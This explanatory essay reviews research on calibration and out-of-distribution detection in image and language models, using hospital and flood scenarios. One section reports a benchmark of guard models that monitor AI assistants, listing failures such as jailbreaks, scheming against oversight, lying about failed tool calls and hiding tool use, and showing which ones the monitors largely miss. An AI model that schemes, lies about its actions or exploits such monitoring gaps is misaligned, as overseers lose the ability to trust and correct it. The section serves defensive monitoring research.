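*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial imagery, seven had learned from everyday photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder to label satellite and aerial images, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. Analysts use models of this kind to map floods, which often come with heavy cloud.

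Almost every model became overconfident, so average confidence is close to accuracy plus ECE. The table lists this sum for all 16 encoders.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

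Confidence fell in every row, but under the heaviest cloud it was still more than four times the accuracy. Sensor noise lowered accuracy more than cloud did, but lowered confidence less. The confidence of one encoder, TerraMind, apparently did not fall under noise, since it was at most 0.90 on clean images and at least 0.90 under the heaviest noise.

None of the three corrections fixed this. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial imagery, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs. Ensembles of five reduced ECE by 0.02 on average and 0.09 at most, but slightly increased it for four of the 15 encoders. Lehmann and colleagues varied only the small classifier on top, so all five members shared the same features. Ovadia's ensembles, which performed better, consisted of whole networks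 that could learn different features.

The Gaussian-process head reduced overconfidence the most. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the signed error (average confidence minus average accuracy). At severity 5, this would still leave confidence at about 0.40 and accuracy near 0.15. The head also tripled the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, so its confidence would be less reliable in everyday use.

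Lehmann and colleagues suggest a reason for the overconfidence. The features from encoders trained on satellite or aerial imagery changed less when cloud or noise appeared, and so did the confidence built on them. Training may have rewarded these encoders for ignoring disturbances. The evidence is a correlation across a few models, and Panopticon is a clear exception. Its features also changed little, yet it was the least overconfident encoder under the team's measure. The team also used synthetic corruptions and never retrained the encoders themselves, and retraining might have changed the result.

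### Why ordinary data cannot supply the correction

Suppose two cities each have a different new virus, but their coughing patients have identical records. In one city 60% of these patients go home, and in the other 95% do. Any method that calculates confidence from the record alone gives the same number in both cities, so it must be wrong in at least one. More calibration data from before the outbreaks would not help, because that data could be identical in both cities.

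Another problem with temperature scaling is that it applies the same temperature to every patient. In the first city, lowering the model's confidence for coughing patients from 90% to the correct 60% would take a temperature of about 5.4. That temperature would also cut from 99% to 70% the model's confidence that a patient with a sprained ankle will go home, even though outcomes for those patients have not changed. Choosing the right temperature requires labelled data from the new conditions, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out, and in a crisis those labels come late.

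Covariate shift is easier to correct. If ambulance patients rise from 10% of the queue to 40%, an engineer can give each past ambulance patient a weight of four and every other past patient a weight of two-thirds, then recalibrate on the reweighted records. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of correction. The chance of each outcome for a given input must be unchanged, and the old data must include the kinds of input that now appear. A new virus can violate the first condition. Heavy cloud violated the second for Lehmann and colleagues, because their 400 calibration images per dataset were all clean and reweighting could not make up for the missing cloudy images.

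### Using confidence to rank cases

A defender of confidence scores can reply that their order matters more than their exact values. If nurses have time to recheck 20 of the day's 200 patients, they can choose the 20 with the lowest scores. Whether those scores are 55% or 75% doesn't matter, as long as the 20 include the patients the model got wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling improves ECE but barely changes the order of cases ranked by confidence, and cannot change it at all when there are only two possible outcomes. Ensembles do reorder cases, and they came closest to the ideal order, in which every correct prediction ranks above every mistake. So the defender is right that calibration and ranking are separate, and a badly calibrated model may still rank cases well.

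Models also get worse at ranking cases by confidence when conditions shift. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on distorted photographs and on tissue slides from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, accuracy on the cases the model kept fell further below what an ideal ranking would have achieved. Lehmann and colleagues found that, on satellite images, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of cases shrank to nothing as conditions worsened.

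Arithmetic explains part of that last result. A model with 84% accuracy that hands over a tenth of its cases can reach at most 93% on the rest. A model with 34% accuracy can reach only 38%, even with perfect ranking, because it makes far more mistakes than it can hand over. But the ranking itself also got worse. A second measure, which subtracts what perfect ranking would achieve, worsened from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Even with perfect ranking, the model with 34% accuracy would have had to hand over about two-thirds of its cases to avoid mistakes, which few hospitals could manage in an epidemic.

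Even when a model's confidence falls too little to show how many predictions are now wrong, its average over many cases can show an operator that something has changed. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that, in their experiments, a model's own confidence could not reveal the shift, which seems too strong for such averages. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 200 has a standard error of about 0.014, so a drop of 0.1 would be clear. For a model like TerraMind, or for patients whose records look the same as before, average confidence would not drop.

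### Evidence that would settle the point

None of these experiments measured confidence during an actual emergency. The most direct test would be to run old models on records from one. Hospitals that kept a triage model from before 2020 could run it, unchanged, on their records from the first months of the pandemic and compare its confidence with what happened to the patients. Banks could do the same with old credit models and records from a recession. Each test should measure how far average confidence fell and when, the gap between confidence and accuracy for the groups whose outcomes changed most, and how many of the mistakes were in the tenth of cases where the model was least confident. Each should also include an ensemble of whole networks, the method with the best record so far.

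If the ensembles kept the gap near 0.05 for those groups, as they did overall on most of the distorted ImageNet photographs, operators could reasonably treat confidence as a first alarm. If average confidence fell early but the gap reached 0.3 or more, confidence would be useful only as a sign that something had changed. If average confidence stayed flat in several different crises while mistakes multiplied, operators would need another source of warning.

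## Whether detectors recognise inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can work even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as unfamiliar inputs get different scores from familiar ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores and tested them mostly on photographs. The best detectors are nearly perfect when unfamiliar images look nothing like the training images, but they miss many that resemble the training images.

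### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The detector takes the largest softmax probability and flags the input if it falls below a threshold:

$$s(x) = \max_c \; p(y=c \mid x)$$

Engineers can allow for overconfidence by setting a detector's confidence threshold high. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks, trained on handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so the detector still had an AUROC of 0.90.

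A second family uses the network's internal features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the best-known version, which applies the Mahalanobis distance. For each known class *c*, an engineer averages the features of the training images to get a centre $\mu_c$. She also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together. A new input with features $\phi(x)$ gets the squared distance to its nearest class:

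$$d(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

This assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many networks break this assumption because their feature vectors vary too much in length. Inputs with short feature vectors then look like training data whatever they show, and plain black images tend to have short ones. On one network, the distance failed 14 of 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images, which should have been easy. It passed all 17 after Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length 1.

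They report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold flags 5% of familiar ones. Much of the literature calls this figure FPR95 too, but "miss rate" is clearer because it counts missed unfamiliar images, not false alarms. Across 44 models, rescaling cut the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%.

Detectors in the third family use a generative model to estimate p(x), the likelihood of the input itself, and flag inputs with a low value. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method has a serious fault, because the model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like its training data. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood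 in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of generative model had the same fault. Nalisnick and colleagues traced it partly to the variance of the images. A bell curve in thousands of dimensions is highest at its centre, but almost no samples fall there, because nearly every sample deviates from the average in many dimensions at once. Images that vary less than the training images can lie closer to the centre and so get a higher likelihood.

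### The tests behind the "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence scores nor feature scores show whether an input came from a new source, and they extend this objection to likelihoods. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio, p(x | new)/p(x), but a generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the denominator.

Even a perfect generative model of the training data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than an inaccurate one. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the centre far below 0 flags the highest values first, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The inaccurate model does better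 only because its centre happens to be misplaced in the direction away from the unfamiliar values, and nobody could know that direction in advance.

Feature scores can miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and one feature score, the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing.

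Confidence scores were sometimes low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is appropriately low. Confidence scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Networks also gave pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, scores as high as those for familiar images.

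To find out how much more a better formula might extract from the same features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector could have this advantage, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar images. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. The team treats the oracle's remaining error as the minimum for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better, but the oracle is still a demanding comparison.

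The oracle also did much better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so the features often contained useful information that the distance did not use. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular kind of novel input, the distance's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one kind were wrong for others. Those that helped one network detect objects from unknown ImageNet-style classes made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection.

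Researchers often fit a detector on part of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the rest. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, also tested detectors on datasets they hadn't been fitted on, to measure how much performance dropped. The table gives AUROCs for an untuned score and for a linear detector fitted on all the features.

| Familiar data | No tuning | Fitted, tested on the same kind of novelty | Fitted, tested on a new kind |
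|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The last column is the relevant one for a crisis. A hospital could fit a detector on records from every past epidemic and get an excellent score on held-out patients from those epidemics, but the detector might still do worse on the next disease than an untuned one. The ImageNet result is more encouraging because some of the benefit of tuning remained. The gap between the two tests also shrank as Lee and Kang added more kinds of novelty to the fitting data, and it was still shrinking when they ran out of datasets.

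### Larger models, ensembles and practice outliers

Larger models detect more unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, confidence-based scores from ResNet-50, an older network, missed 77% to 82% of the images. Scores from a large version of DINOv2, a network trained on a huge collection of internet images, missed 45% to 56%. The oracle's error on this task fell slowly as models grew and was still above 5% for the largest. Some of the apparent progress may also come from networks having been trained on the "unfamiliar" objects, since detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures.

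The case against ensembles is weaker. Ensembles and related Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They showed this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. However, enough data can determine every weight in a single linear layer, whereas whole networks can agree on all the training data and still disagree elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how well an ensemble of whole networks would detect unfamiliar inputs.

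Outlier exposure adds outliers to the training data and trains the model to spread its confidence evenly over all the classes on them. This helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers in its training data. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of familiar objects. The better detection is not worth this loss in a crisis, when an operator needs the model to keep working on familiar cases in worse conditions.

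An extra "unseen" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often accepted hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

### Near and far novelty

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near novelty in image benchmarks as usually meaning unseen classes similar in meaning to the known ones. Detectors can perform very well on far images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a detector that applied the Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Over nine pairings of image datasets, the detector's largest version had an average AUROC of 0.994 and a lowest of 0.970.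 It needed no labels and only one pass through the network for each image. DINOv3 did not learn its features by sorting images into the known classes, so it was also less likely to discard what those classes have in common.

Near images are harder to detect. The next table compares near and far results from two sources. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, to check whether an image fits the known class names better than a list of other words. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images. The table includes ViM, which combines features with class scores and had the second-best average on near images.

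| Familiar images | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 (CIFAR-100) | 1.000 (digits) | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | 0.842 (NINCO, hand-checked new objects) | 0.967 (textures) | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| Tumour cells | 0.627 | 0.848 | Gutbrod and colleagues |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.811 | 0.553 | Gutbrod and colleagues |
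| Brain MRI | 0.984 | 1.000 | Gutbrod and colleagues |

In the surgery row, unlike the others, the far images (bowel polyps and eye operations) were harder to detect than other kinds of abdominal surgery. Confidence did even worse on them, with an AUROC of 0.33, so the classifier was usually more confident about an eye operation than about the surgery it knew. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in videos of robotic kidney surgery on pigs.

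The hardest current test is probably Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues' *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from another collection, so a detector may respond to differences in photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead searched ImageNet's own validation set for labelling mistakes and found 655 images whose subject belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a small striped fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". Every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of these images. The best classifier trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet missed 64.4%, even though it used a much larger DINOv3 model than the one that did so well on the nine pairings.

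These images are harder to detect than a typical unfamiliar input, because each had already fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. But a new disease that doctors mistake for a cold is hard to detect for the same reason. If a detector performed this well in the hospital example, with 20 new-disease patients among 10,000, it would catch seven of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

A hospital also can't assume that the detector that does best on a photograph benchmark will do best on its own images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that methods based on confidence or class scores tend to do better on everyday photographs, while methods based on features tend to do better on medical images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise found that the best detector for CLIP-style models depends on the subject of the images.

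### What theory guarantees

Any detector can miss a new disease. One that flags 5% of familiar patients accepts the other 95%. If every patient with the new disease has a record like the accepted ones, the detector misses them all, however much past data the hospital has.

More formal results use PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, will very probably get as close as required to the best possible error rate. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) derives a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. It also finds that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable.

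Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data required can differ from case to case (non-uniform learnability), rather than one amount having to be enough in every case (uniform learnability). This may explain why detectors often work despite the impossibility proofs. It is of little help to a hospital preparing for an unknown disease, however, because the hospital may be unable to tell how much data its own case requires.

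### Which kind of novelty a crisis produces

Some crises change the whole input, as when heavy smoke covers a camera's view or a blackout darkens every street at once. Such changes should be easy to detect, though that depends on which features the detector uses. Gutbrod and colleagues tested detectors on videos of surgery in which smoke from burnt tissue partly filled the picture. The detector that performed best overall had an AUROC of only 0.65 on the smoky frames. The smoke was often away from the instruments, and the team suggests that the network, which was trained to recognise instruments, barely encoded it.

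A new disease is more likely to combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose oxygen level and breathing rate have a correlation of −0.6, because patients who are short of oxygen usually breathe faster. A patient with a familiar lung infection has an oxygen level two standard deviations below average and a breathing rate two above, so his Mahalanobis distance is 2.2. A patient with the new disease has the same low oxygen level but an average breathing rate, and his distance is 2.5. A detector that uses only these two measurements and flags 5% of familiar patients has a threshold of 2.45, so it narrowly flags him. If the record has 18 more independent measurements, all ordinary, the threshold rises to 5.6 but his distance rises only to about 4.9, so the detector misses him.

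In a crisis, a hospital might also open a tent with a portable scanner and a shorter admission form, and a detector could respond to those changes instead of the disease. Gutbrod and colleagues saw something similar in tumour images. Their best detector almost perfectly separated familiar cells from those of another species, which came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse when only the type of cell was new. They concluded that it relied heavily on changes in the images' appearance, which it picked up from the network's early layers.

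In the tent, such a detector might flag nearly everyone, including people with broken wrists. The flags would correctly show that conditions had changed, and a drift detector could use their count. But a nurse could not tell from them which patients had the new disease. In the main building, where only the disease was new, the detector might flag no one.

### Evidence that would settle the point

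The best test would use a real new disease and hold everything else constant. A hospital could build detectors from chest X-rays taken before 2020 and set each detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 1,000 patients. It would then run them on X-rays from the same scanners and departments, taken in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Running them on X-rays of influenza patients from earlier winters would show whether the detectors were responding to the new disease or to lung disease in general. The comparison should include a classifier's confidence, the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 features, and a detector tuned on earlier outbreaks, since Lee and Kang's results suggest that tuning could either help or hurt.

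If a detector flagged half of the first hundred COVID-19 patients but few influenza patients, Li and colleagues' objection would matter much less in practice. If it flagged 5% or fewer of the COVID-19 patients scanned on the old machines but most of those scanned on newly installed ones, it would be detecting the hospital's response to the crisis and missing the disease. Repeating the test on street scenes from real blackouts and loan applications from the start of a recession would show whether either result holds outside medicine.

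## What language models' perplexity, embeddings and stated confidence reveal

Early evidence of a crisis often arrives as text, such as nurses' notes, calls to a helpline or questions to a chatbot. An operator can measure how poorly a language model predicts that text (its perplexity), measure how far the text's embedding lies from those of familiar text, or ask the model how confident it is in its answers. Perplexity jumps at a new word, but averaging over many words hides the jump, and perplexity rises much less when the word appears again. Distances between embeddings often reflect language or length more than danger, and models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

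### A new word is surprising once

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with *N* tokens, $u_1$ to $u_N$, is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that text, so it is a reasonable measure of familiarity. But typos and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* also made statements less familiar to the models without changing their meaning. In a hospital, perplexity could therefore rise because of a new disease or because a nurse made typos.

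*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest measurements of new words, using an older model. The model was trained on news published up to September 2017 and tested on articles from 2018 and 2019. The paper identifies 287 emerging words, which were frequent in the test articles but absent or much rarer in the training data. One was "Novichok", the nerve agent in a 2018 poisoning case.

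| Words in the 2018 and 2019 articles | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All words | 22 |
| Emerging words, all mentions | 110 |
| Emerging words, first mention in an article | 695 |
| Second mention, with the first still in the model's memory | 76 |
| Second mention, with the first no longer in memory | 2,719 |

When the first mention of a word is still in the model's context, the model can copy it, which improves prediction but weakens the alarm. Many chatbots search the news before they answer, and the results put the new disease's name into the context. The name is then no longer very surprising, wherever it appears. The same happens if a developer adds a paragraph about the outbreak to the chatbot's standing instructions. To keep the signal, an operator would have to measure each user's message on its own, with a model that has not been exposed to the news.

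Updating the model also weakens the signal. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their model on the test articles as it processed them, the perplexity of first mentions fell from 695 to 357.

"COVID-19" is an obvious example of an emerging word because nobody had written it before the pandemic. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, trained a separate small model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only text that existed by the end of that year. They also trained the 2022 model further on each earlier year's text, a common way to imitate an older model. These imitations gave "coronavirus" and "COVID-19" lower perplexity than the true pre-pandemic models did, because they retained some knowledge from later text. Testing whether a language model would have detected the pandemic therefore requires a model that was never trained on text about it.

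Even such a model would have had little to detect at first, because the first patients with a new disease arrive before it has a name. Their notes mention coughs and fevers, words that are common in hospital records.

### One odd word in two hundred

A second problem is that perplexity is averaged over all the words in a text. Suppose a nurse writes a 200-word note in which 199 words have a perplexity of 22 and one is a new word with a perplexity of 695. The perplexity of the whole note is 22.4. She would have to use about six different new words to raise it by 10%.

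Feng and colleagues saw this dilution when they tested monitors for language models on conversations. Perplexity worked well on extreme flattery, where many of the tokens were unusual, but badly when an assistant lied about a failed call to an outside tool, because only a few tokens in the conversation were unusual.

An operator could instead count the notes that contain at least one very improbable word, and compare this week's count with last month's. Misspellings and new brand names would add to the count, but they appear every week, so a sudden rise could still stand out. Average perplexity over many documents is a poorer choice for monitoring. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that it rises in months with longer articles, regardless of topic. Missing two years of news also raised it very little. On one of their collections, the model trained up to 2017 had a perplexity only 6% higher than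 that of a model trained partly on articles from the test period.

### What embeddings made of COVID-19 articles

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token or a whole text. The usual detector averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, then computes the Mahalanobis distance between that average and the averages of familiar texts.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging token embeddings can also remove the evidence that a text is unfamiliar. Suppose each token's embedding has only two numbers. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token in the unfamiliar texts resembles a familiar one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a distance computed from the averages cannot separate them.

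AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones, each emphasising tokens whose embeddings point in a particular direction. It learns these directions from familiar texts, then compares each weighted average with the corresponding one for the whole training collection. In tests on a model that summarises BBC news, with the threshold set as usual to flag 5% of familiar texts, AP-OOD missed an average of 5% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 28% for the best earlier method.

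They also tested Pythia-160M, a general language model that is tiny by current standards, on several kinds of text they treated as unfamiliar, including articles about long COVID. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the miss rate.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-COVID articles | 0.895 / 69% | 0.755 / 98% | 0.918 / 40% |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 / 65% | 0.757 / 91% | 0.864 / 57% |
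| Tweets | 0.992 / 3% | 0.979 / 11% | 0.991 / 2% |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 / 87% | 0.547 / 88% | 0.681 / 91% |

Despite a high AUROC of 0.895, perplexity missed more than two-thirds of the COVID articles, because most of them scored higher than a typical familiar text but lower than the most unusual 5% of familiar texts. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar texts, the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 2% of the COVID articles, which is worse than flagging at random.

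AP-OOD flagged 60% of the COVID articles, the most encouraging result here. It would probably flag a smaller share in the first weeks of an epidemic, because researchers wrote these articles after the disease had a name and its own vocabulary. All three methods were nearly perfect on tweets, which differ from most other text in style as well as subject.

A larger model might do better, but companies rarely publish what their large models were trained on. Hofmann and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell which texts are unfamiliar to those models.

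### When distance measures length, or ranks texts backwards

Unfamiliar texts in a benchmark are often longer or shorter than the familiar ones, so a detector can do well by measuring only length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested for this by comparing only texts of similar length. One score, which measures how a text's representation changes across a model's layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 for distinguishing spam from ordinary text messages. When lengths were matched, the AUROC dropped to 0.530. On jailbreak prompts it dropped from 0.836 to 0.455, slightly worse than guessing.

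Other scores were less affected. One score's AUROC on spam fell from 0.890 to 0.828, and Saghir's own distance measure improved slightly. So length does not explain all of the apparent skill, but a hospital that skipped this check could end up with an alarm that responds to short notes. Nurses probably write shorter notes when the waiting room is full, so the alarm might go off during an epidemic but also on any other busy night.

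Saghir also found that distances can rank texts in the wrong order. He used nine features of how a small model processes a text, with ordinary tweets as the familiar group and hateful tweets as the unfamiliar one. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.644, so the features contained useful information. Distance from the familiar tweets, computed from the same features, had an AUROC of 0.444, which means that a hateful tweet was, more often than not, closer to the familiar group than an ordinary tweet was.

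The reason is much the same as for the images that Nalisnick and colleagues tested. The hateful tweets were centred some distance from the familiar texts, but they varied less. For example, suppose that nine independent features each have a standard deviation of 1 among familiar texts, so the average squared distance from their centre is 9. If a new group is centred one unit away and has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each feature, its average squared distance from the familiar centre is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. By this measure, the new texts look more normal than the familiar ones.

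Notes about an epidemic could easily form a tight cluster, since hundreds of patients arrive with the same complaint. A drift detector that measures how many notes fall in one region would catch this, but one that scores each note by its distance from the centre would not. Saghir found the same reversal with ironic tweets, but it is far from universal. Of ten earlier comparisons, five ranked the groups correctly by distance and five were inconclusive. All the models were small, with at most four billion parameters.

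### Harmful and harmless novelty

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would not identify which texts matter. Feng and colleagues' MOOD benchmark measures how much such detectors add to a guard model. The team trained its own guard model on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those seven. They added the detector's score to the guard model's, using the largest weight that did not reduce the share of known failures caught.

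The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The guard model has nine billion parameters, and the last column adds perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Failure left out of training | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming against oversight | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
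| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Adding a detector to the guard model improved detection with little extra computation. Feng and colleagues report a rise from 38.8% to 45.7%, but this average includes familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, of which the guard model alone already caught 91%. In a different family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and a detector did at least as well as one with 32 billion parameters and no detector. But nearly all of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. The detectors hardly helped when an assistant lied about a failed tool call, which is the example the team uses to illustrate why detectors should help. Adding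 only the Mahalanobis distance did a little better, at 2.7%.

An ensemble of five guard models caught an average of 29.5% across the seven failures, less than one model alone. The models' scores were so similar that they rarely disagreed.

Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms on 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. Perplexity was much less sensitive to the change of language, and with only perplexity added, the model flagged 10.9%.

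A service with 100,000 conversations a day would normally have about 1,000 false alarms at the 1% threshold. If 5,000 of those conversations were harmless questions about an emergency, and the detector flagged them as often as it flagged Swahili, the total would rise to nearly 5,900. The reviewers may also be dealing with the emergency themselves that day. Swahili is an extreme case because every word changes, and questions in English about a flood or a fever would presumably set off fewer alarms.

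A quick repair is to add some of the Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. After the team added 20, the detector flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili conversations and caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This worked because someone already knew that the 20 were harmless. The distance contains no information about harm, so it can't be used to choose them. If the team had added 20 harmful conversations instead, the detector would have treated similar ones as normal.

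In the first week of an epidemic, it is hard to judge which conversations are harmless. Suppose users begin asking about an old malaria drug as a treatment for the new disease, and the chatbot answers with doses. A reviewer has to classify those conversations before doctors know whether the drug helps or kills. If she wrongly labels them harmless, the repaired detector will stop flagging the conversations she most needs to see. MOOD cannot show how often this would happen, because it has no harmful conversations in Swahili. Nobody has measured whether the repaired detector would still catch those.

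### What models say about their own certainty

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 yes-or-no questions to five leading models of late 2025. The questions came from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on sports, politics and other events, and all were settled after the models' training data ended. Nel instructed the models to be calibrated.

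| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Wrong when at least 90% confident | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 21% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 15% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 31% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 28% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 32% | 0.297 |

The highest calibration errors are probably overstated. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Its scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a figure below 50% only once. If a model correctly answers "no" with 95% confidence, the calculation treats this as a failed 95% forecast of "yes".

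The second and third columns avoid that confusion. They show average overconfidence of 5 to 16 points, which is poor but much less alarming than 0.395 suggests. The error rates at high confidence are more worrying for anyone who plans to let a model act alone whenever it states 90% confidence.

These were also ordinary questions about ordinary weeks. The results show that models are overconfident about things they cannot have learned, but they don't show how much confidence falls when a model moves from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones. Measuring that would require a matching set of questions about the period before the training data ended.

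*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) comes closer. It tests two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on English trivia, the same trivia translated into Marathi, a language of western India, and 201 questions about local events reported in the Marathi press. The models gave their confidence once before answering and once after. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering |
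|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.071 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.122 |
| Local Marathi events | 0.421 | 0.378 |

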